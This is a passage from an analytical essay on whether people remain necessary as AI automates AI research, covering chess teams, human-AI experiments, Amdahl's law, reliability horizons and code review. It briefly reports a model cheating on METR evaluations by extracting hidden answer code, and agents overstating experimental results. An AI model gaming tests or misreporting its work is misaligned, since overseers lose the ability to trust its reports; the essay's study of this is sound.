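Edwards disagrees that the human has become useless. In a 2017 game, Edwards played a bishop move that engines had rejected for days because it seemed to lose a piece. They evaluated it as winning only when Edwards made them analyse a position several moves later. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Edwards says the winning ideas were "computer checked but human inspired", and challenges anyone who thinks a laptop running Stockfish would do as well to prove it. But that game came before the newest engines, which use neural networks. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards writes that these engines changed everything and that the main hope left for humans may be slow manoeuvring in blocked positions.

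The draws don't prove that people add nothing. Chess is probably a draw with good play, so a slightly stronger team may still be unable to win. Everyone in these events also has an engine, and a fair test would include some engines playing without human help. Cotra claims that someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would leave the humans out. That seems right, since paying a person to spend years on an event in which nobody wins a game at the board is a large expense with no visible return. Research differs from chess because it has no known best result, so a small improvement in the choice of experiments could still show up as progress.

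Computers overtook the best human chess player in 1997, yet human-engine teams were still ahead of engines alone in 2014, so at least 17 years separated the chess equivalents of parity and supremacy. Cotra expects about one year between them in AI research, because AI at parity would speed up its own improvement, which chess engines could not do. If that feedback is weak, chess suggests that people could remain useful for a long time after AI has become the better researcher.

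### What experiments on human and AI teams found

Outside chess, adding a person to a better machine has often made the result worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

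The average combines two opposite results, and the difference between them matters more for supremacy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. One reason is that people have trouble telling when to overrule an AI. The same paper cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings. In other studies, people discounted correct AI advice. Results also varied by task, with the 2024 analysis finding losses in decisions and gains in creating content, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025). That analysis found no clear effect either way among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

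Newer AI has not eliminated the losses. *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), an automated update by the same research group, found that teams beat humans alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 of the comparisons also tested the AI by itself, and in those the teams did worse than the better of the human and the AI by 0.35. Results varied widely between studies, and some teams clearly do gain. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people made stock-ordering decisions with advice from a language model and a standard ordering algorithm. They scored about 10% higher than the better of the person with the algorithm and the model with the algorithm.

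These experiments compare working alone with one way of working together, so they don't show what the best arrangement would achieve. Most participants also had far less practice with their AI than Cramton and Stephen had with their engines. Still, the results are a reason for caution about human review. A company that lets people overrule a better AI on every decision may already be losing output, though the same people would help if they stepped in only where they knew more.

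### Comparative advantage and the costs it leaves out

According to a well-known argument, people will always have something to contribute, however good AI becomes. The argument comes from the economist David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a country gains from trading even with one that makes everything more efficiently. The gain depends on comparative advantage, which lies with whoever gives up less other work to do a task.

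Suppose an AI agent can plan 100 experiments or check ten datasets in an hour, while a person can plan one experiment or check one dataset. Although the agent is better at both tasks, a person who spends the hour checking a dataset saves the agent six minutes, enough to plan ten more experiments. The person could have planned only one in that time. Anyone who saves AI time is useful as long as the company is short of it.

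Firms follow similar reasoning when they decide what to automate. In Jones's model, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces more per dollar than a person does, so people can keep tasks that AI does better but at too high a price. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this will often last, because each further gain in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the one before. It estimates that, of the work computer vision could do, firms acting alone would find it worth automating only a share that accounts for about 11% of the pay. The share rises sharply when many firms use one system and split its development costs. An AI company that runs a million copies of one research agent is close to that second situation, so the 11% figure is a poor guide to how much research the company would leave to people.

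Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where comparative advantage leads once AI can do every kind of work and compute keeps growing. If AI did some essential tasks and people did the rest, the people's share of the work would stay fixed and soon hold everything up. AI therefore ends up doing every task that growth depends on, including the ones where people have a comparative advantage. They can still work alongside it, and output becomes a sum:

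output = constant × (compute + compute that human work saves).

Except in work that growth doesn't depend on, each person is worth the compute needed to replace them. Suppose a company has enough compute to do the work of a million researchers and also employs a thousand people, each as productive as one of the million. Removing the people would reduce its output by about 0.1%. The company passes any removal test in use, even though each of the thousand still adds to its output, as would the next person it hired.

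In Restrepo's model, people always add something, because working with them uses no compute. Working with real people does use some. In the dataset example, the person saves the agent six minutes. If the agent needs seven minutes to explain the task, answer questions and check the result, the company loses a minute of the agent's time whenever it accepts the help. Other agents may also be waiting for the dataset, which now takes an hour instead of six minutes. A person will always have a comparative advantage in something, but it may be too small to make up for the attention their help requires and the delay it causes.

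As research speeds up, waiting for people to respond probably becomes a bigger problem than the expense of briefing them. Cheaper AI lowers the cost of writing a briefing, but people still read at the same speed. If the agents do in a day what used to take them a month, waiting a day for an answer holds up thirty times as much work as before.

Critics of the Ricardo argument often cite the fate of working horses. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, but far fewer than before the car, and that no economic law ensures enough jobs for everyone or pay above a given level. A commenter on *What about the horses* adds that starting a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes, while producing a new human one takes about 20 years and $300,000. That cost affects how many researchers society will train, but it matters less to an AI company, which hires adults whose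 upbringing someone else has paid for.

A company has to pay for the resources its people use. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that when an essential input is scarce and hard to expand, extra labour adds less. In AI research that input is compute for experiments, and companies already spend more on it than on staff. The experiments a researcher chooses run on chips that agents could have used. If agents would get 10% more progress from the same chips, and the researcher contributes nothing else, the company would be better off without the researcher even if the researcher worked for free.

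## Rare leftover tasks and uneven abilities

A residual task is one that still needs a human after AI has taken over the rest of the work. A researcher who adds nothing on most days may still be the only one who can fix a particular fault, so what a company loses by removing its people depends on which tasks AI cannot yet do. Companies and forecasters often describe progress as a percentage, such as "95% automated", but no one can tell from that figure alone how fast the company now works or whether it could manage without people.

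### The limit set by the remaining 5%

In its general form, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up, S:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the work AI now does, and s is how many times faster that work has become. If AI does its part instantly, p/s falls to zero and S reaches its limit, which is 20 when p is 95% and 100 when p is 99%. The gap is much smaller if AI is only ten times as fast as people were, because S is then 6.9 at 95% and 9.2 at 99%. A leftover task can therefore go from a minor delay to the main obstacle just because AI gets faster at everything else. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

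Amdahl's law also helps with a dispute about how much faster employees would have to work to double the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times, and at about eight times in the AI Futures Project's model, while an estimate by Anthropic implies roughly 40 times. With S = 2, the law gives 63%, 57% and 51% as the corresponding shares of progress that depend on how fast employees work. These shares are only illustrative, because none of the three estimates came from this formula. But they suggest that people who differ eightfold about the speed required may differ by only about 11 percentage points about how much of the work is limited by employees' speed rather than by something else, such as compute.

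METR's Thomas Kwa applies the same reasoning to programming. If half of a team's time goes to work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, even free and instant code could at most double the team's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

### Weak links

Amdahl's law treats research as a fixed series of steps. Real organisations can sometimes make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. For example, a team with few good ideas can test more mediocre ones. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model that allows for this to a limited extent. (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, a different economist from the Jones who modelled how laboratories assign tasks to machines.) In a simple version, output is

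Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set it below one, which makes every task essential. If a company had an infinite amount of every task except one, its output would equal the amount of that one task. They call such tasks weak links.

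If a company has AI do unlimited amounts of 19 out of 20 equally important tasks, while people do the last one as before, the gain in output depends heavily on σ. With σ = ½, output rises 20-fold, as in Amdahl's law. With σ = ¼ it rises only 2.7-fold, and with σ = ¾ it rises 8,000-fold. The removal loss is 100% in all three cases, as in METR's model.

Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller version of the model to US data and found that machines' productivity at a task had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. A firm automates a task when a machine and a person cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. If firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, the US private sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and equipment) up to 2023, even with machines improving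 as fast as they did. Better machines do little for an economy that uses them only on the same tasks as before, because the other tasks limit its output.

The two economists also simulated future economic growth. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates the way the computer industry has, incomes in the model explode, becoming infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are gone.

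These dates are weak evidence about AI research because they concern the whole economy, including a great deal of physical work, and rest on historical automation rates that Jones and Tonetti estimated partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated each year. But the order of events applies more widely. Where every task is essential, most of the acceleration can come very late, after a long period in which a high percentage of tasks has been automated but growth still looks ordinary.

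### Three ways to count a percentage

A percentage of AI research can mean the share of tasks, of work hours, or of output that would stall without a human.

O*NET, the standard list of tasks in the American economy, covers about 1,000 occupations, but its entry for computer research scientists has only 15 tasks, the first of which is roughly to solve problems involving hardware or software. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a much more detailed list of AI research and development tasks, with more than sixty in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running things, analysing results, and communicating them. The "running" group, for instance, covers watching training runs for trouble, keeping large clusters of chips healthy, and keeping released models available to users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over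 its parts at very different times. It made especially fine distinctions among decisions that need taste, such as whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe.

That rule makes the list more useful, but it also lets whoever writes the list partly decide the percentage. If AI can do 57 of the 60 tasks, the company has automated 95% of them. If the writer then splits one of the three remaining tasks into five, the figure drops to 89%, although nothing at the company has changed.

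Anthropic's index weights each task by human working time. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad request while a person supervises. Claude produced some of the ratings behind the index, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

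Even an accurate 26% would be a poor guide to the overall speed-up. If the work Claude led had become instant and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's law would allow a speed-up of at most 1.35 times. The AI Futures Project used METR's autumn study to calculate a speed-up of 1.7 times for Anthropic. The two figures are compatible because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, and the share it leads may have risen after August.

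AI also changes what work gets done, and for this reason a commenter on the Redwood Research blog calls the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. For example, if agents write ten times as many software tests as anyone would have paid a person to write, AI's share of the work goes up even though no human task has gone away.

The third count, of what would stall, can give a completely different result from the other two. Suppose a company's 500 researchers work a total of a million hours a year. Twice a year, the training run for its flagship model starts to fail. The loss climbs, and the cause might be bad data, faulty chips or a mistake in the code. Ten people spend a 40-hour week finding the cause each time, or 800 hours a year in total. AI can do everything else. If finding the cause is one of sixty tasks on a list, the company has automated 98% of its research by task.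 By hours it has automated 99.92%, and its research could go up to 1,250 times faster under Amdahl's law. But if the people leave and the agents can neither fix the problem nor work around it, the next failure ends the flagship run. The agents can keep running small experiments, but none of the results will reach a new flagship model.

A three-month removal test that fell between two failures would find no loss at all.

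Rarity also makes the task harder to automate. Two failures a year provide little data for training an AI system and few chances to test it, particularly if each failure has a new cause. Agents can already do some work of this kind. Claude traced the crashing jobs at Anthropic, but it could reproduce the fault and try one setting at a time. That is much harder when a fault appears only after weeks of training on tens of thousands of chips.

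### How leftover tasks disappear and new ones appear

A task that people have always done may be essential only to the way people do research. The company in the example doesn't have to teach AI to diagnose the failure. Agents could go back to a copy of the model saved before the trouble began, skip the data that came next, and continue training without learning the cause. If each recovery wasted 5% of the year's training compute, two failures would waste 10%, which is a tolerable loss for a company that no longer needs its staff.

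Agents can also make up for a weakness by doing more of what they are good at. When Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on software tasks, tried to automate safety research, the biggest obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. Greenblatt often compensated by having the agents carry out a project far more thoroughly than a person would, including a lot of low-value work. This is wasteful, but it got agents through parts of relatively simple projects that would have taken an unaided person between a day and a few weeks.

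Redesigning the process can remove a task. The company could train its flagship in shorter stages and test each stage before starting the next, so that a failure never sets training back more than a few days. Jones and Tonetti model this kind of change by keeping the list of tasks fixed and letting the procedures change. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. The two economists avoid adding new tasks because, in a world of weak links, each new task could reduce output. This keeps the model simple, but their simulations therefore leave out new tasks, which are one of the main reasons people might stay useful.

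Automation does create new work in practice. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three AI-generated mathematics manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge of AI research could create a similar burden of replication and review. At Anthropic, human review had already become the bottleneck for code. But people may not always have to do such work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents got good at troubleshooting, and one team stopped the sessions and spent the time improving other systems.

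Epoch AI acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress by routes very unlike present research, and any list based on human workflows would then leave out the work that mattered. In an extreme example from Greenblatt, AI can do easily checked software tasks a trillion times faster and more cheaply than people, but its other abilities have not improved. Greenblatt thinks AI research would still accelerate enormously, perhaps through huge numbers of small experiments. Epoch AI's list might show people at such a company doing every task that needs judgement, even though most of the company's progress no longer depended on them. The list could also overstate automation if the new route contained a step that still needed people and the list had no entry for it.

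### Where AI is strong and where it is weak

AI capabilities are jagged, meaning that systems are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that look no harder. This makes leftover tasks harder to predict than they would be if AI mastered work from easiest to hardest for people.

Greenblatt underestimated how uneven AI systems' abilities were. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon on easily checked software tasks to be about four times METR's figure, but later estimated 20 times and considered even more than 100 times plausible. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the horizon was two to three times shorter than METR's. Based on the 20-times estimate, the same systems could therefore manage easily checked tasks 40 to 60 times as long as the randomly picked ones.

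When work is easy to check, agents can correct it themselves and developers can reward good work during training. Greenblatt saw agents do much worse on tasks that only their developers can check than on tasks the agents can check themselves. The further drop on tasks that are hard for anyone to check was much smaller. This suggests that the agents' own checking matters more than rewards during training.

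Little AI research has this property. The exceptions include writing a fast version of an experiment from an exact specification, building simple internal tools, and trying out prompts against a cheap benchmark. Most other experiments are expensive to evaluate or need judgement to set up and interpret. Greenblatt thought this judgement was improving substantially more slowly than agents' general abilities, perhaps because it comes mainly from pre-training. But Greenblatt also believed much current progress comes from fairly unexciting research, so fast agents with mediocre taste could still speed up progress a lot if people supplied the ideas.

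OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the company estimated how often agents finished a task without human intervention between 1 August and 18 October. The estimates were 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at each was independent, agents would finish both unaided about 20% of the time, far less than the 52% average of the two rates suggests.

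The 25% is consistent with AI writing most of the code at leading companies, because OpenAI's estimate includes only the tasks where nobody stepped in. AI can write nearly all the lines of a program while a person steps in several times to correct its course. Serving code also tends to run across many machines at once, and Greenblatt lists such distributed systems among the kinds of software that are hard to build by trial and error.

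On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better delegation could account for some of the rise. The figures also exclude work that researchers do themselves. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote. The agents' abilities are therefore probably more uneven than they appear from the success rates.

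Agents have been weakest at research judgement, but there are signs that this is changing. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still complained about agents' judgement in interviews. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key pre-training insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

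### Four models of how automation proceeds

Participants in the CSET workshop often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas about what happens to the leftover tasks. Toner and colleagues describe four of these ideas.

In the first, the explosion, AI takes over a growing share of the research, and research as a whole becomes 20% faster, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times faster. AI can't do some tasks at first, but research is by then moving so fast that it soon can. People who expect an explosion cite the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and they tend to see present weaknesses as temporary. For example, models may have struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard because of the software connecting them to the computer, in which case better tools would fix the problem. OpenAI's rising success rates are consistent with this view, although they cover only seven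 months.

The fizzle begins the same way, but each round of research yields too little improvement to keep progress accelerating. Capabilities level off even as AI does more of the work. This could happen because discoveries may become harder to make, or because compute may run short however many capable agents a company has. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. This possibility is easy to overlook because people often treat full automation and an intelligence explosion as the same event. In a fizzle, a company could remove all its human researchers without losing anything and still make only slow progress.

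In the Amdahl's law model, AI automates some areas, such as coding and running experiments, but others, such as devising whole new research programmes or operating data centres, still need people. Research goes at a manageable pace and never becomes fully automatic. The main argument for this view is that the tasks AI has mastered so far may differ in kind from the rest, because they are unusually easy to describe and assess. If so, rapid progress on them would only bring AI sooner to the point where the remaining tasks need people. Greenblatt's comparison of easily checked tasks with ordinary ones is good evidence that this difference exists, but it doesn't show that the difference will last, and Codex's contribution to GPT-6.2 Astra is some evidence that it won't.

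Toner and colleagues call the last model the expanding pie. In this model, research may go very fast, but people keep finding that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. The review work at Anthropic and the OpenAI team that moved on from its office hours are small examples. But people remain central only if they find new tasks faster than AI learns them, which gets harder as AI learns faster.

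The matter is hard to settle with evidence because each side can interpret the same unautomated task to fit its view. An optimist about automation sees a source of future acceleration, and a sceptic sees a bottleneck. A company could still learn something by keeping a dated record of what its people do that AI cannot. If the same few tasks remain and take up a growing share of people's time, that favours the Amdahl's law model. If unfamiliar tasks replace the old ones, which Toner and colleagues recommend watching for, that favours the expanding pie. If the record only gets shorter, that fits both the explosion and the fizzle, and the company would have to check whether its models were improving faster or more slowly to tell which. The record may give little warning, though. Toner and colleagues point out that evidence of progress on the most sophisticated tasks, such as setting a research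 direction, might not appear until shortly before full automation.

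## How reliable AI must be before nobody checks its work

Even when AI can do a task, somebody may still have to check the result. A company whose staff check everything its AI produces still depends on them, even if they do little of the original work. How long it needs them depends partly on how often the AI makes mistakes, and even a small error rate matters a great deal over a long project.

### How small errors compound

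Suppose a project has 100 steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the project. If the errors are independent, the agent succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time, which means making a hundredth as many errors.

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR instead measures them by how long a skilled human would need. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours, however quickly the system works. METR mainly reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate, but few companies would leave a system unsupervised if it failed half the time.

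The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get from one success rate to another in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In this model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, no matter how far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon is a kind of half-life. If T₅₀ is that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

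S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The horizon for a success rate p, meaning the length of task the agent completes with that probability, is T₅₀ × ln(p)/ln(0.5), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is therefore about one seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

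METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Under Ord's model, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of less than a minute and a half.

Ord calculated that if horizons kept doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. Anthropic has since put the doubling time at roughly four months, which would shorten the gap to about two years.

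### How well newer models fit

The constant-rate model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original data, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The fit was worse for OpenAI's GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

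Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k).

A k of 1 gives the constant-rate model, and a k below 1 means the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. The table shows how much difference this makes.

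| Failure rate | Success on a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.1% | 14 minutes |
| Falling, as for AI (k = 0.6) | 6% | 50 seconds |
| Falling faster, as for people (k = 0.37) | 20% | Under 1 second |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. But the last figure is hard to believe, since people succeed more than 99% of the time at plenty of tasks that take longer than a second. The Weibull curve is probably unreliable so far from the 50% point. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, which would bring the 50-second figure back up to about 17 minutes. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

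Even the 50% horizon has become hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. Cheating also makes measurement harder. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

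### Agents that repair their own mistakes

The 37% figure assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. Suppose instead that the agent still makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs a share r of them. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an unrepaired mistake is then (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r))¹⁰⁰, which is 90% if it repairs nine mistakes in ten and 99% if it repairs 99 in 100.

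Ord took the good fit of the constant-rate model in 2025 as a sign that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. If agents become good enough at recovering, the model will no longer fit at all. Redwood Research's essay on software tasks argues that an agent that can keep noticing and fixing its mistakes can do tasks of any length, so each doubling of the task length it can handle should eventually be easier than the one before.

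Hamilton's falling failure rates may be a sign of such recovery, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the agent's failure rate on each task were constant. Ord had made a similar point about human results, which combine data from people of different ability.

Agents can also fix only the mistakes they notice. Redwood Research's essay predicted that by the end of 2026, the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks would be years or even decades, while the 90% horizon would be closer to hours or days. Under the constant-rate model, a 50% horizon of one year would mean a 90% horizon of almost eight weeks. The predicted gap is much larger, probably because agents can fix every fault their own tests reveal, but more work doesn't help if the tests miss something important.

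### When a human check is worth its cost

A company doesn't need perfect AI before it stops checking. It gains from a human check if

p × c × D > K,

where p is the chance that the AI's work contains an error, c is the chance that the person catches it, D is the damage the error would otherwise do, and K is the cost of the check, including the delay.

Suppose an agent sets up a small experiment that uses $200 of compute, with a 5% chance of an error that wastes all of it. If a researcher would catch half of such errors by reading the setup for 15 minutes, the check would save 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5 on average. At $200 an hour, the researcher's time would cost $50, not counting any delay, so the check would pay only if the agent were wrong more than half the time.

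Suppose a flagship training run costs $200 million, lasts 100 days, and has a 1% chance of a mistake that would waste half of it. If reviewers again catch half of such mistakes, the check saves 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 million = $500,000 on average. Five engineers working on it for two days cost $16,000. If the chips can do other work during the review, so that the delay costs only $200,000, the company should check. But if the chips stand idle, two days cost $4 million, and the check isn't worth it unless the chance of a mistake is above 8%. The company would do better to schedule the review before the chips become free.

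A $200 experiment can also do far more than $200 of damage if the agent running it reports a false improvement and the company puts that change into its flagship model. Larger trials will often expose the error before then, so a company can leave thousands of small experiments unchecked and have people look only at the few results it is about to spend a lot of money on.

In the version where the chips stay busy, the check costs more than it saves once the AI's error rate falls below about 1 in 230. The company could try to reach that rate by improving the AI, but Li and colleagues argue that going from good to nearly perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, though an AI company can spread that cost over millions of uses. A law or the company's own policy may also require a check that costs more than it saves.

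### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

A company that wants to drop a check has to know that the error rate is low enough, and a clean record is weaker evidence of this than it looks. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, which is about 3/n when p is small. After 100 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total.

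A large company could collect that many trials for routine code changes, but not for flagship runs. Showing that an AI meets even the modest threshold of 1 in 230 would take about 700 launches without a serious mistake, and a company makes only a few such launches a year. It could test the AI on small runs, but some faults appear only at full scale.

The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If the company detects only half of them, a clean record in n trials gives an upper limit of about 6/n on the failure rate. The cheating that METR found is also a problem here, because undetected cheating is recorded as success. The trials also have to resemble the work the system will do later. A new model may fail in ways that the old one didn't, so a company that replaces its models every few months has to rebuild much of the evidence each time. It may never finish 30,000 trials of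 one model on a rare kind of task before the next model arrives.

### What makes some work easier to check

In mathematics, a reader may need to place little trust in a proof's author. In 2026, AI systems solved long-open problems and produced versions of the proofs for checkers such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. The AI can make many mistakes along the way because the checker rejects every failed attempt. It would reject an invalid step caused by a sign error, the kind of mistake that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts in October. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

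Ordinary software is harder to check because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Machine-learning research is harder still. Redwood Research's essay gives the example of changes that make a full-scale training run more efficient. Some of these alter what the model learns, and finding out whether they did any harm takes expensive experiments. It is also difficult to judge the quality of a new reinforcement-learning environment (a set of tasks on which a model practises), and according to the essay, it is unclear how much damage a batch of flawed environments would do.

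Results in machine learning also vary by chance from run to run, so agents can make a useless method look good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents that overstated their results so much that researchers had to check every one. Checking such a result properly means paying for new runs and deciding whether the comparison was fair. AI could therefore become good enough to publish mathematics without human referees while its training experiments still needed human checks. The best models fall short even on more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

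### Review becomes the bottleneck

At software companies, AI has sped up the writing of code more than the completion of tasks, which still depends on people checking the code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) estimates the effects of AI coding tools using records from 718 firms that adopted them at different times. In its August version, coding agents increased lines of code by 30%, but the number of finished tasks didn't rise significantly, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent more of the code back for revision.

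The two economists updated the study in November with data up to August 2026. According to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), the increase was now 44% for lines of code and 13.7% for finished tasks, although the second figure was only borderline significant. The second figure is also above the limit in the earlier version, so either the newer agents help more or the estimates aren't very stable. Changes took 56% longer to get approval, and firms shifted labour from coding (down 23%) to review (up 43%).

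Woodruff argued that most teams would approve work without properly checking it, and withdrew the claim days later after reading the study. Reported bugs did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers were catching many of the extra mistakes. But the firms studied all pay for software that analyses their engineering work, so they may be more careful than most.

Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews, and a new employee takes time to learn it. Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years and found that software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Companies therefore have a strong reason to let AI do the reviewing.

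### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code before it is merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, and found that it would have caught about a third of them. Skilled engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement. But because the test includes only bugs that reached users, it doesn't measure how many of the bugs that people normally catch would get past Claude. A company would need to know that before it stopped having people check the code.

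Many companies already use AI to review AI-written code. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers reported by Kerner (2026) in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so the respondents may use it more than most. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79% of firms had adopted AI review tools by the November update, but people still did most of the reviewing. AI may do a larger share in public code repositories. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents.

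An AI reviewer may fail to see the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both are copies of one model. Suppose that 5% of errors are invisible to every copy, and that each copy independently misses 10% of the rest. The share of errors that gets past n reviewers is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ.

One AI reviewer misses 14.5% of errors, two together miss about 6%, and no number of them gets below 5%. Adding a person who catches half of the errors that no AI reviewer can catch would lower that minimum to 2.5%. In the checking condition, c therefore has to be the person's chance of catching an error that the AI reviewers have missed. A person who finds 80% of all errors may add nothing if the AI reviewers find the same ones.

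A company could use a reviewer from a different developer, but this is rare. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that a different AI product reviewed only about 1.6% of the code changes that identifiable agents submitted. Different products may also share blind spots, since their developers train them on similar data. To find out, a company could plant errors in its code and record which ones each AI and person catches. This would also let it measure c instead of guessing.

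### Whether AI can replace the last human checker

One argument for expecting AI to take over checking is that human review scales badly. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, observes that review used to keep up because senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it. Agents now write much faster than anyone reads. Osmani uses Claude Code or Codex to sort through incoming changes and calls such tools the best help available for keeping up with the code they generate. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that researchers who found human bottlenecks in software development also expect better AI to ease them. To replace human reviewers, AI only needs to be good enough that the extra errors a person would catch no longer justify the wait.

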